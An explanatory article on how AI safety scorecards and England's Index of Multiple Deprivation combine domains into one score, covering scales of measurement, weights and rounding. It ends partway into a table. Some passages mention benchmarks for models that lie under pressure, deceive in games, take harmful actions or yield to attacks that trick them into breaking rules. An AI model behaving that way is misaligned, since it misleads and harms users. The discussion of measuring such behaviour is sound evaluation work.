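# Combining AI safety evaluations into one score: ordinal and cardinal aggregation, and what the Index of Multiple Deprivation teaches

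## What is a composite safety score, and what do "ordinal" and "cardinal" mean?

A composite safety score combines several separately measured aspects of an AI model, or of the company that makes it, into one number, usually to rank models or companies. These aspects can be as different as how well a model resists being tricked, how truthful its answers are, and what rules a company has for whistleblowers. Each aspect that gets its own score before they are combined is called a domain. The individual measurements used to score a domain, such as the result on one benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks), are called its indicators.

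Composite scores are common outside AI. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD and the European Commission's research centre, cites a review that counted more than 160. England's Index of Multiple Deprivation ranks neighbourhoods on seven domains, and its guidance tells users to rely on the ranks rather than the scores.

An invented example shows what goes into one. Suppose an evaluator has tested three models, Ash, Birch and Cedar.

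| Model | Capability (fitted ability score) | Robustness (attacks that succeed) | Honesty (reviewers' grade) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 152 | 10% | C |
| Birch | 146 | 20% | A |
| Cedar | 140 | 50% | D |

The capability figure is a statistical estimate from many benchmark results, and higher means more capable. The robustness figure is how often attempts to trick the model into breaking its rules succeed, so lower is better. A panel assigned the honesty grade after reading the model's answers. Published comparisons also include capability alongside safety measures. For example, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports capability, robustness, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), privacy and transparency for ten models.

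### From test results to one number

*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) divides the work inside a single benchmark into three steps: selecting the questions, scoring each answer, and aggregating the scores. In the simplest case, ordinary accuracy, the evaluator uses every question, scores each answer 0 or 1, and takes the mean. A composite score repeats these steps with whole benchmark results in place of single answers. The evaluator must also convert the results to a common scale, because they come in different units, and decide how much each should count.

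Normalisation deals with the units. A common method, min-max, gives the worst model in each column 0 and the best 1, and places the others in proportion:

normalised score = (value − worst value) / (best value − worst value)

Birch's robustness, for example, is (20 − 50) / (10 − 50) = 0.75. To apply the formula to the letter grades, we first convert them to the usual American grade points, where A is 4, B is 3, C is 2 and D is 1. If each domain then gets a weight of one third, aggregating by weighted sum means averaging the three columns.

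| Model | Capability | Robustness | Honesty | Composite score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 1 |
| Birch | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 2 |
| Cedar | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 3 |

The evaluator could have done almost every part of this differently. The OECD handbook includes other normalisation methods, such as replacing each value with its rank, measuring its distance from the mean in standard deviations, or measuring its distance from a target or from the leader. Choosing equal weights means judging that the domains are worth the same. A common scale also doesn't make the tests themselves alike, as *EvalSafetyGap* explicitly warns. In its own table, 13 of the 70 basic values are estimates. The paper plays down the ranking of individual models because its composite mixes how models behave with what companies disclose.

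### Dominance and compensation

A rank shows position in the order but not the size of the gaps. Ash leads Birch by 0.03 and Birch leads Cedar by 0.75, but both leads count as one place in the ranking.

Ash and Birch both dominate Cedar, meaning that each is at least as good as Cedar in every domain and better in at least one. Cedar therefore stays last in a weighted sum whatever positive weights are chosen, and under any normalisation that keeps each column in order. Neither Ash nor Birch dominates the other. Ash is more capable and harder to trick, but Birch is more honest, so the table alone does not settle which is better overall. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) allows that when systems excel at different tasks, a single ranking from worst to best may not exist, and the most one can have may be a partial ordering, which leaves some pairs unranked.

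In practice, many pairs are unsettled. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025) covered ten safety domains and found that no provider dominated across all of them. The six best models each averaged above 83%, but all six usually failed to give safe responses on privacy and impersonation.

An average can hide a failure like that because it allows compensation, meaning that a good result in one domain offsets a bad one in another (called cancellation in the reports on England's deprivation index). In the invented table, if attacks on Birch succeeded 24% of the time instead of 20%, its robustness would fall by 0.1. A rise of 1.2 points in its ability score would add 0.1 to capability and leave the composite unchanged. This trade-off follows from the equal weights and the gap between the best and worst models in each column, rather than from anyone's decision.

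### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

The three columns of raw results also contain different kinds of numbers (or letters), which support different claims, and normalisation hides this difference.

The standard classification of measurement scales comes from Stevens (1946), *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*. In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science had asked a committee of physicists and psychologists whether human sensation can be measured, and after seven years of debate they still disagreed. Stevens argued that the dispute was really about the meaning of "measurement", which he defined broadly as assigning numerals to things according to rules. Different rules produce different kinds of scale, which are distinguished by which changes to the numbers leave the scale as useful as before.

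Length is the easy case. As *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) puts it, inches and centimetres are equally legitimate, so a conclusion about length should not depend on which of them somebody used. A swap of this sort is a permissible change of scale. A statement is meaningful, in the technical sense, if it stays true or stays false under every permissible change. (A meaningful statement can still be wrong.) The kinds of scale that matter here are these:

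| Scale | Example | Permissible change | "Safer" | "Safer by more" | "Twice as safe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Letter grade | Any that keeps the order | Yes | No | No |
| Interval | Fitted ability score | Multiply by a positive constant, add a constant | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ratio | Failure rate | Multiply by a positive constant | Yes | Yes | Yes, of failures on that test |

For the ability score, "more capable" replaces "safer". Interval and ratio scales are both called cardinal. Stevens also defined a nominal scale, where numbers are only labels, like those on football shirts.

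Stevens's example of an **ordinal** scale was the hardness of minerals, which geologists can put in order without knowing how much harder one is than the next. Letter grades are also ordinal. Writing A, B, C and D as 4, 3, 2 and 1 keeps their order, and so does writing them as 100, 99, 98 and 3. Birch's honesty grade is higher than Ash's in both versions. But Birch leads Ash by 2 points and Ash leads Cedar by 1 in the first version, while in the second those leads are 2 and 95, so we can't tell from the grades alone which lead is larger. We also can't say that Birch is "twice as honest" as Ash, because 4 against 2 in the first version becomes 100 against 98 in the second.

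**Interval.** Temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit has equal steps and an arbitrary zero. A fitted ability score aims at the same status, and the model behind it shows why. In the version that Hofmann and colleagues use, the probability that a model answers a question correctly is

p = logistic(a(θ − b))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The logistic function is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Only the difference θ − b enters the formula, so adding 50 to every ability and every difficulty alters no prediction. Doubling them all alters nothing either, provided each a is halved. Zero and unit are therefore free. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, uses this freedom in its Epoch Capabilities Index, which fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and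 GPT-5 at 150. Absolute values on the index mean nothing by themselves, but a rise from 100 to 110 is in theory as impressive as one from 140 to 150. On such a scale Ash's lead over Birch equals Birch's lead over Cedar, six points each. That Ash is "9% more capable" than Cedar (152 against 140) is an accident of where the zero sits.

Researchers disagree about whether the equal steps are real. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) reports that some defend an interval or even a ratio reading of such scores, while others point out that any order-preserving change to the fitted abilities gives an equally valid model. The sceptics have a point. If we stretch the top of the ability scale and replace the S-curve with one stretched to match, every predicted probability stays the same. The forum essay *General capability and capabilities generally have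 no good y-axis* likewise compares the Epoch index to IQ, whose intervals depend on modelling assumptions. So a gap in fitted ability is cardinal only if we accept the curve used to fit it.

**Ratio.** A failure rate is on a ratio scale because its zero means no failures and isn't an arbitrary choice. Turning 0.1 into 10% only multiplies by a constant, so we can still say that attacks on Birch succeeded twice as often as attacks on Ash. That doesn't make Ash twice as safe, because Ash resisted 90% of attacks and Birch 80%, a ratio of only 1.125. The ratio of failures also depends on the set of attacks, and a harder set might give failure rates of 40% and 50%. The same essay gives the example that scoring six out of ten rather than four doesn't make a pupil 50% better at maths. A rate can therefore be a ratio scale for failures on a test but at most an ordinal guide to robustness in general.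 *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) treats it as a basic condition for quantitative claims that a benchmark should specify what real-world quantity its score measures and whether differences in score can be interpreted.

### Models and the companies that make them

A model score describes how one version of one system performs on stated tests. The Risk Index in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, for example, averages results from six tests of risky behaviour. A company score covers conduct that testing a model could not reveal. For the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks, seven experts graded nine companies using evidence on 37 indicators, in domains including governance, information sharing and plans for existential risks.

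Company grades do include model results, as one ingredient. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) placed several model benchmarks in a domain called "Current Harms", alongside watermarking and user privacy. The Future of Life Institute's *Stanford's HELM AIR Benchmark* (2025) gives the results for one of these benchmarks, using a single model to represent each company. Alibaba Cloud's Qwen3 scored 0.79 out of 1, ahead of Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.74. Yet in that edition Google DeepMind received a C overall and Alibaba Cloud a D-. The two rankings can differ without contradiction because the benchmark compares models, while the grade compares organisations. But a reader choosing a model to deploy could easily rely on the wrong one. A company grade also can't help them choose between two models from the same developer.

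### Why people want one number

Perrier argues that clear measurement standards would help buyers compare AI products and ensure that sellers meet their contracts. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) presented the Future of Life Institute's grades as a matter of vendor governance. Campaigners want to put pressure on companies, and the institute says it makes companies' practices comparable in order to put their reputations at stake. Rankings are also easy to report. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) could report in one line that xAI had fallen from fourth place to seventh. Regulators need measures they can base rules on, and Perrier suggests licensing thresholds that use validated ones.

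These users need different things from the score. A buyer who will always choose the safest supplier needs only the order. If the safest supplier costs more, the buyer also needs to know how much safer it is, so the gaps between scores must be meaningful. Someone setting a licensing threshold needs a score that will mean the same thing next year, when the models being compared have changed. Min-max scores like those above can't provide this because they depend on which other models are in the table.

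The OECD handbook says that a composite is easier to interpret than a long list of indicators but can hide serious failings in some of them. It also describes an ongoing disagreement between "aggregators", who think a single summary figure captures something real and gets policymakers' attention, and "non-aggregators", who would stop at the list because they consider the weights used to combine the indicators arbitrary.

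Like the weights, the grade points are arbitrary. Ash beat Birch by 0.78 to 0.75 with the usual points. Letter grades fix only an order, so the evaluator could equally have made each grade worth twice the one below it, with A as 8, B as 4, C as 2 and D as 1. Ash's honesty score then drops from 0.33 to 0.14 and its composite to 0.71, while Birch stays at 0.75 and takes first place. The ranking changes even though the models' answers and the reviewers' grades stay the same. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) explains that averaging presupposes a meaningful scale of differences, which ordinal criteria do not supply. Stevens was more relaxed about this. He thought that averages of ordinal data often lead to fruitful results, but go wrong to the extent that the steps between values are unequal.

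Cedar comes last under both conversions because of the evidence, while Ash's lead over Birch came from the points assigned to the grades. Both kinds of place appear in the same column of a published ranking, so for any composite safety score, the question is which parts of the order reflect the evidence and which reflect the arithmetic.

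## How does England's deprivation index combine seven domains, and why are users told to rely on ranks?

The Index of Multiple Deprivation is the official measure of relative deprivation in England. It ranks 33,755 neighbourhoods of about 1,500 residents each, from 1 (most deprived) to 33,755 (least deprived). The series began in 2000, and the housing ministry published the seventh edition in October 2025. The government uses the results to help allocate public money. For example, the Home Office has used them to assess demand for policing, and school funding formulas use a related index of children in low-income families.

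Like the invented score for Ash, Birch and Cedar, the index combines unlike things into one number. Its 55 indicators include burglary rates, exam results and broadband speeds. *The English Indices of Deprivation 2025 Technical Report* (McLennan, Noble and colleagues, 2025) sets out each step. Following Peter Townsend's work on poverty, it defines deprivation as unmet need of any kind, whether or not lack of money is the cause. It also treats deprivation as cumulative, so a neighbourhood with two kinds is worse off than a neighbourhood with only one.

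### From 55 indicators to seven domains

| Domain | Weight (%) | What it covers | How the indicators combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 22.5 | People on low incomes, mostly identified through benefits | Count as a share of residents |
| Employment | 22.5 | Working-age people kept out of work by unemployment, illness or caring | Count as a share of working-age residents |
| Health and disability | 13.5 | Early death, illness, disability, mental health | Factor analysis |
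| Education and skills | 13.5 | School results and absence; adults' qualifications and English | Factor analysis for children, a simple share for adults |
| Crime | 9.3 | Violence, burglary, theft, anti-social behaviour and other offences | Factor analysis |
| Barriers to housing and services | 9.3 | Travel times; housing costs, overcrowding, homelessness, broadband, access to GPs | One travel score; equal weights for the rest |
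| Living environment | 9.3 | Condition of homes; air quality, noise, road accidents | Equal weights indoors and outdoors |

The weights add up to 99.9 because of rounding.

Before combining anything, the designers adjust most of the indicators for chance. In a small neighbourhood a few extra hospital admissions can change the rate a lot from one year to the next. The adjustment, called shrinkage, moves each neighbourhood's figure towards the average of a larger group. The neighbourhood's own figure gets the weight

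w = (1/s²) / (1/s² + 1/t²)

and the group's average gets the rest. Here s² measures how uncertain the neighbourhood's figure is, and t² how much neighbourhoods in the group differ from one another. The calculation uses log-odds, the logarithm of the number of people affected divided by the number unaffected, and then converts back to a rate.

Suppose that 10 of the 200 people at risk in a neighbourhood are affected, a rate of 5%, while the group's rate is 10% and t² is 0.1. Then w is 0.51 and the adjusted rate is 7.2%. If instead 100 of 2,000 people are affected, the raw rate is still 5%, but w is 0.91 and the adjusted rate is 5.4%.

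McLennan and colleagues argue that official records need this adjustment even though they count everybody, because a full count is still a sample in time, and another year would have produced somewhat different numbers.

The designers use factor analysis only where they think one hidden variable drives all the indicators. For example, poor health in a neighbourhood raises both emergency admissions and early deaths. Factor analysis uses the correlations between the indicators to estimate how strongly each one reflects the hidden variable, and weights them accordingly. The designers also checked whether any of these groups of indicators reflected a second kind of deprivation, and found that none did. They don't assume that one hidden variable drives both overcrowding and broadband speed, so they give those indicators equal weights.

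### From ranks to a score

The seven domain scores are still not comparable. An income score of 0.38 means that 38% of residents are income deprived, while health and crime scores can be negative. The designers therefore rank all the neighbourhoods in each domain and divide by 33,755. This gives a number R, which is 1 for the most deprived neighbourhood and close to 0 for the least. They then convert R into a score X between 0 and 100:

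X = −23 ln(1 − R(1 − exp(−100/23)))

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the term exp(−100/23), about 0.013, makes the top score exactly 100. Some values show the shape of the curve:

| R | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2.4 | 6.5 | 15.6 | 31.0 | 50.4 | 63.8 | 87.0 | 100 |

The most deprived tenth of neighbourhoods takes up half of the scale. Going from the 99th percentile to the top adds 13 points, as much as going from the bottom to the 44th. McLennan and colleagues want this because the index is for finding the most deprived places, and they accept that it separates the less deprived ones poorly.

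The index is a weighted sum of the domain scores. A neighbourhood at the 90th percentile for income and employment deprivation and at the median for the other five domains scores 0.45 × 50.4 + 0.55 × 15.6 = 31.3. Ranking these totals gives the published order.

Income deprivation starts as a proportion, which is a ratio scale, but the later steps change the kind of scale. Ranking removes the size of the gaps between neighbourhoods, and the curve then adds new gaps. The size of the new gap between two neighbourhoods depends on how many others rank between them and how close they are to the deprived end, not on how many more people are poor in one than in the other.

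### How much cancellation does the curve allow?

The designers also chose this curve to limit compensation between domains, which they call cancellation. For example, a neighbourhood could be the worst in England for income and the best for access to housing and services. If the two domains have equal weight, averaging its plain ranks puts it exactly in the middle. Averaging its transformed scores gives 50, while a neighbourhood at the median in both domains gets 15.6.

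McLennan and colleagues state that the first neighbourhood would be at the 90th percentile overall, and describe this as roughly 10 per cent cancellation. The constant 23 in the formula is meant to produce this result. Whether it does depends on how the two domains are related, because where a score of 50 ranks depends on the other neighbourhoods' scores.

If the two domains rank neighbourhoods almost identically, nearly every neighbourhood has about the same score in both, and its average is about that score too. An average of 50 then corresponds to R = 0.898, so the claim is right. But if the domains agree this closely, hardly any neighbourhood would be worst in one and best in the other.

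If the domains are unrelated, few neighbourhoods score highly in both, and an average of 50 is more unusual. Writing k for 100/23, the share of neighbourhoods with an average below 50 is

(1 − e^(−k) − k e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k))² = 0.955

which puts our neighbourhood at about the 95th percentile. And if the two domains ranked neighbourhoods in exactly opposite orders, it would tie for most deprived in the country. For two domains with equal weight, then, the report's figure probably understates how well severe deprivation in one domain survives the averaging.

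But the index has seven domains, and cancellation across all of them can be much larger. A neighbourhood that is worst for income and best for everything else scores 22.5. That is only the 63rd percentile if domains mostly agree, which is the assumption behind the 90th percentile figure. A neighbourhood that is worst for crime and best for everything else scores 9.3, which is the 34th percentile. The "10 per cent" figure therefore applies to a pair of equally weighted domains, not to the whole index.

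Such extreme profiles are hypothetical, but the published results also show that severe deprivation counts for more than widespread moderate deprivation. All of the 3,375 neighbourhoods in the most deprived tenth overall are also in the most deprived tenth for at least one domain. About two thirds are in the most deprived tenth for four or more domains, and 32 neighbourhoods are there for only one.

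### What the official guidance permits

*The English Indices of Deprivation 2025 Research report* (Noble, McLennan and colleagues, 2025) states that a neighbourhood with an overall score of 60 is not simply twice as deprived as one with a score of 30, and recommends using ranks and deciles (tenths of the ranking) rather than scores. Ranks can't be compared as ratios either, since a neighbourhood ranked 1,000th is not half as deprived as one ranked 500th. The ministry's answers to common questions, *English indices of deprivation 2025* (2025), say the index shows that one area is more deprived than another "but not by how much".

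The ratio between two scores depends on a constant in the formula, which the designers set at 23. Suppose one neighbourhood is at the 74th percentile in every domain and another is at the 94th. They score 30 and 60. If the constant were 50, they would score 51 and 83, so the second score would no longer be double the first, even though nothing about the neighbourhoods had changed.

The income and employment domains are exceptions, as are two supplementary indices covering children and older people in income-deprived households. Their scores are proportions, so Noble and colleagues allow users to compare them on an absolute scale. In the most deprived 1% of neighbourhoods, 68.1% of people are income deprived, against 7.3% in the least deprived fifth, and users can therefore say that the first rate is more than nine times the second. For the other five domains, as for the overall index, Noble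 and colleagues tell users to rely on ranks.

Using ranks prevents one kind of mistake, but it doesn't make the ranking independent of the formula. With equal weights, a neighbourhood that is the most deprived in one domain and the least deprived in another scores 50 whether the constant is 23 or 50. A neighbourhood at the 80th percentile in both domains scores 36 with a constant of 23 and 59 with a constant of 50, so changing the constant changes which neighbourhood ranks as more deprived. The domain ranks are the same in both cases, so the overall order depends on how far the designers let low deprivation in one domain cancel high deprivation in another.

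The ministry also warns that a neighbourhood with little deprivation is not necessarily rich, because the index does not measure wealth. It says the index is not suitable for identifying deprived individuals either.

### Where the weights come from

McLennan and colleagues concede that there is "no ultimate method" for measuring multiple deprivation, but say the choice of weights is "not arbitrary". They argue that income and employment should count most, because research such as Townsend's treats them as central, and that domains with more reliable indicators should count more. These two criteria are reasons for putting the weights in a certain order, but they don't explain why income gets 22.5% rather than 20% or 30%.

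Outside researchers describe the weights less reassuringly. Smith, Green and colleagues (2018), in *Re-thinking the English indices of multiple deprivation*, call weighting "subject to judgement" and add that no scientific and absolute method exists. Watson, Dibben and colleagues (2019), in *Testing the Expert Based Weights Used in the UK's Index of Multiple Deprivation*, call weights "normative judgements". The geographers Kiely and Strong (2023), in *The Indexification of Poverty*, go furthest, calling the weighting of an index "ultimately political" and the process often arbitrary. These descriptions are compatible with the official one, since a judgement can be reasoned even if other people would make it differently.

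Deriving the weights from the data wouldn't remove the judgement. Watson and colleagues imagine a country where everyone in bad housing is also in bad health and has no mobile phone. Because the three problems always occur together, a method based on correlations gives them equal weight, although going without a phone is surely the least serious. If the government then rehouses 90% of the people in bad housing, the correlations fall and housing loses weight, even though it matters as much to people as before.

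The main test of the weights asked what the public's preferences imply. The government commissioned it from Dibben, Atherton and colleagues (2007), who reported it in *Investigating the Impact of Changing the Weights*. Watson and colleagues are the same six researchers, and their later article revises some of the figures. They derived weights in three ways:

- **Experience of exclusion.** A survey of about 1,500 people had asked whether lack of money had made them feel isolated or depressed in the past year. The researchers estimated how much each kind of deprivation raised the chance of a yes.
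- **Choices between people.** They posted a questionnaire to 1,000 households, and 251 replied. Each respondent saw 16 pairs of imaginary people with different problems and chose which of the two most needed government support.
- **Public spending.** They divided central and local government spending for 2003–04 among the domains and took each domain's share as its weight.

For four of the domains, Watson and colleagues state the lowest and highest results:

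| Domain | Weight in the index (%) | Range across the three methods (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 22.5 | 21.6–25.4 |
| Education and skills | 13.5 | 11.4–13.0 |
| Employment | 22.5 | 3.8–17.4 |
| Living environment | 9.3 | 8.2–24.0 |

All three methods gave employment less weight and health more weight than the index does. Dibben and colleagues therefore suggested considering a swap of the two weights, to 22.5% for health and 13.5% for employment. They also found that the swap would make little difference to the overall ranking.

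McLennan and colleagues cite this research as support for the existing weights and describe the overall agreement as close. That is fair for income and education, but hard to accept for employment, where the index's weight is above the whole range of estimates, or for living environment, where one method produced nearly three times the weight of another. Watson and colleagues suspect that the questionnaire's wording explains the 24%, because it described homes as "decent" or not and people may have reacted to the word. Respondents were also judging who should get help, which is a different question from who is most deprived. Spending reflects what problems cost to tackle as well as how much voters care about them.

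The ministry has never made the swap, and the weights are the same as in 2004. Most respondents to its consultations wanted to keep them. Smith and colleagues cite an earlier finding that 89% of users were broadly satisfied with the ranking system and its weights. But this is weak evidence that the weights are right, since users also value continuity between editions.

For the 2025 edition, Chris Dibben and Chris Lloyd reviewed the statistical methods, including the weights, and concluded that reweighting would not notably change the results. Their one recommendation was about shrinkage, which moves each neighbourhood's value towards the average for a larger group. Earlier editions used the average for the local authority, which can include very different places. For most of the adjusted indicators, the new edition uses the average for neighbourhoods of a similar social type within the authority.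 Both reviewers also co-wrote the technical report, so the review was not fully independent. The report's discussion of the weights also doesn't give the number of neighbourhoods that would have changed rank under different weights.

Users who disagree with the weights can choose their own, because the ministry publishes the transformed domain scores. McLennan and colleagues note that public health analysts, for example, may want to leave out the health domain when they study how deprivation affects health.

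### Districts, years and nations

Many users want to compare whole districts, of which England has 296. The ministry publishes seven summary measures and declines to call any of them the best. Noble and colleagues illustrate the differences with two rural coastal districts, Swale in Kent and Torridge in Devon, where 1 would be the most deprived district in England:

| Measure | What it summarises | Swale | Torridge |
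|---|---|---|---|
| Average rank | Ranks of all neighbourhoods | 59 | 54 |
| Average score | Scores of all neighbourhoods | 62 | 94 |
| Most deprived tenth | Share of neighbourhoods in England's most deprived 10% | 59 | 193 (joint) |
| Extent | Share of people in England's most deprived 30% of neighbourhoods, with the worst counting most | 81 | 152 |
| Local concentration | Average rank of the worst neighbourhoods, containing 10% of residents | 40 | 160 |
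| Income scale | Number of income-deprived people | 120 | 261 |
| Employment scale | Number of employment-deprived people | 116 | 261 |

Torridge is slightly more deprived than Swale on average rank but much less deprived on every other measure. Swale has some very deprived neighbourhoods and many that are much better off, which cancel out when we average their ranks. Torridge is more uniform and has no neighbourhood in the most deprived tenth. Scores cancel out less when averaged, because the curve stretches the deprived end of the scale. One official summary therefore averages the scores that the guidance tells users to avoid, and using its results means accepting the curve.

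Which district is most deprived also depends on the measure. Blackpool comes first on average rank, average score and local concentration. Middlesbrough comes first on the share of neighbourhoods in the most deprived tenth, Manchester on extent, and Birmingham on both counts of people. Middlesbrough is second on average score but 21st on average rank.

Comparisons over time are even more limited. A neighbourhood can improve and still fall in the ranking if others improve faster, and if every neighbourhood improved at the same rate, no rank would change. The index has also changed. The 2019 edition had 39 indicators, while the new one has 55, of which 20 are new and 14 are substantially modified. The new edition also uses redrawn neighbourhood boundaries and counts prisoners in the population for four domains. Because of these changes, Noble and colleagues advise against directly comparing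 even the income and employment rates with earlier editions.

About half of neighbourhoods (51%) are in the same decile as in 2019, compared with 82% for the most deprived decile. Six neighbourhoods moved from the most deprived decile to the less deprived half. We can't tell from the ranks alone whether those six improved or whether they moved because the indicators changed.

Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have their own indices, and the ministry warns against comparing them directly with England's. The four indices use similar methods but different indicators, periods and sizes of area. Smith and colleagues compared the weights in earlier editions. Scotland's 2016 index gave 28% each to income and employment, and Wales's 2014 index gave 5% to crime, compared with 9.3% in England's. No official index covers the whole UK, although a Nuffield Foundation briefing describes a UK-wide index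 that researchers have built from census data.

### Criticism of the index

In *Measuring neighbourhood deprivation*, Deas, Robson and colleagues (2003) called an early version of the index "a commendable advance" in many respects but found significant limitations. Watson and colleagues cite them as questioning the reliability of the weights. Officials have responded on the weights with the research and consultations described above.

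Smith and colleagues object that the index can't show whether the same people have several problems. If half the people in a neighbourhood have low incomes and half have serious health problems, the index treats the neighbourhood as having multiple deprivation whether or not these are the same people. McLennan and colleagues answer that only people are deprived, and that the index describes an area by how many of its residents are. That definition is clear, but it leaves the overlap between problems unmeasured.

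Most income-deprived people live outside the most deprived neighbourhoods. The most deprived fifth of neighbourhoods contains a fifth of the population, and 47.9% of the people there are income deprived, against 23.2% in England as a whole, so these neighbourhoods contain only about 41% of all income-deprived people. A programme that used the ranking to work only in these neighbourhoods would miss the other 59%, even if the ranking were perfect.

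Power to Change, a charity that funds community businesses, relied mainly on the overall index. Smith and colleagues advised it to build its own version from the published components to suit its purpose.

Kiely and Strong criticise what rankings do to the places at the bottom. They describe how a candidate for the US Congress used a photograph of Jaywick, an Essex seaside settlement that the index had ranked the most deprived place in England, to warn voters in Illinois about their future. They argue that rankings exaggerate differences between places and imply that each place is responsible for its own condition. They don't want to abandon indices, and admit that they have used this one to choose or justify their own research sites. They propose an index that the people it describes help to design.

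Jaywick's position does not depend on the weights. In 2025 a neighbourhood in the Jaywick area was one of only two in England in the most deprived tenth for all seven domains, so it would score above 50 with any weights. The complaint about exaggerated differences is harder to answer, because ranks don't show how close two places are. Near the middle of the scale, two neighbourhoods 1,000 places apart may differ by little more than one point out of 100. Deciles hide most of these small differences, but they still put the neighbourhood ranked 3,375th in the most deprived tenth and the one ranked 3,376th outside it.

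## How do published AI safety scorecards combine their domains?

AI safety scorecards use simpler rules than the Index of Multiple Deprivation, which ranks every neighbourhood in each domain and converts the ranks to scores along a curve before adding them up. The AI Safety Index, the Risk Index and Stanford University's HELM Safety take plain averages. AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, measures how often a system gives unsafe answers and compares that rate with a reference system's. SaferAI, a nonprofit, rates the plans that companies publish for managing risk.

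### The AI Safety Index: averages of experts' grades

For the Summer 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute gathered evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026, and sent it to seven reviewers, who graded the domains closest to their own expertise. Reviewers don't score the 37 indicators one at a time. A reviewer reads all the evidence on, say, Meta's governance and gives it a single letter. The institute converts the letters to grade points, from 4.3 for an A+ down to 0 for an F, and averages twice:

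domain score = sum of the reviewers' grade points / number of reviewers who graded the domain

overall score = sum of the six domain scores / 6

These are the results, with the number of indicators in brackets:

| Company | Risk assessment (6) | Current harms (9) | Safety frameworks (4) | Existential safety (4) | Governance (4) | Information sharing (10) | Score | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
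| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | F | C- | D- | F | F | D | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | D- | F | D | F | F | D | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F | F | D- | 0.47 | F |
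| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D- | 0.33 | F |

The "current harms" domain combines safety benchmarks with privacy, watermarking, reported incidents and military work. "Existential safety" covers plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Three of the four governance indicators concern whistleblowing. Information sharing includes how a company lobbies on AI safety laws.

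Each domain counts for one sixth of the score, however many indicators it has. If reviewers weighted indicators equally within each domain, each of the four governance indicators would make up 4.2% of the total, and each of the ten information-sharing indicators 1.7%. But the institute sets no weights within a domain, so reviewers decide how much each indicator counts.

The grades for current harms show how much this discretion can affect the results. xAI's Grok 4.3 has the third-best Risk Index score of the eight models with results, and it ties with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on HELM Safety. xAI still got an F for the domain, while Google DeepMind got a C. Reviewers cited reports that people had used Grok to generate sexual images, including images of minors, and no formula sets how many benchmark points to deduct for such a record.

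Reviewers also have to decide what to do when indicators conflict. A company that lets anyone download its best model does worse on the indicator for protecting safeguards, because users can retrain the model to remove the safeguards. It does better on the privacy indicator, because users can run the model on their own machines. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral all release their best models this way.

The evidence on a company can also come from different models. For xAI, the institute used Grok 4.1 for dangerous-capability tests and Grok 4.3 for safety benchmarks.

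The published letters are less precise than the scores, and the institute seems to round down. Anthropic got a C+ (2.3) for a score of 2.66, which is closer to a B- (2.7). If we convert the domain letters back into points and average them, every company falls 0.06 to 0.31 points below its published score, as we would expect from rounding down.

The rounding rule affects the headlines. If the institute had rounded to the nearest grade, xAI's 0.65 and DeepSeek's 0.47 would both have become a D-, and it would have reported one failing company instead of three. OpenAI would also have kept its C+ from the previous edition, because its score of 2.28 is only 0.02 short of that grade. One passage in the institute's report gives OpenAI a C+. Axios reported a C for both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, although their scores are 0.27 apart.

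Rounding also explains why Z.ai ranks above Alibaba Cloud, by 0.88 to 0.87. Alibaba Cloud dominates Z.ai on the letters, with the same letter in five domains and a better one in governance, but Z.ai's unrounded score must be higher in at least one of those five. Readers therefore can't work out the published order from the domain letters alone.

The grade points matter most at the bottom of the scale. Most neighbouring grades are 0.3 or 0.4 points apart, but an F is 0.7 below a D-. A third of the 54 domain grades are Fs, so the size of that step strongly affects the weaker companies' scores.

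The institute asks reviewers to apply absolute standards instead of ranking companies against each other, so in principle, adding Mistral in this edition did not change any other company's score, as it could have under min-max normalisation. The institute also kept 35 indicators from the previous edition and added only two, so that readers can follow companies over time.

The Future of Life Institute says the index should help policymakers and the public tell real safety measures from empty commitments. It acknowledges that it relies mainly on public information, that it cannot verify companies' claims, and that letting experts choose their own weights makes it harder to keep grades consistent across reviewers and domains.

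### The Risk Index and HELM Safety: averages of test results

The other two averages rate models, and a fixed calculation takes the place of the reviewers' overall judgement. The Center for AI Safety's Risk Index runs from 0 to 100, and lower is safer. It averages six tests, which measure how far a model:

- helps with hazardous virology questions
- gives in to attacks on AI agents
- is more confident than its accuracy justifies
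- lies under pressure
- deceives others in text-based games
- takes harmful actions in text adventures.

*HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) takes the plain mean of five tests covering violence, fraud, discrimination, sexual content, harassment and deception. The score runs from 0 to 1, and higher is safer.

The Future of Life Institute collected these results in May 2026. It had none for Meta's model.

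| Model | Risk Index (lower is safer) | HELM Safety (higher is safer) |
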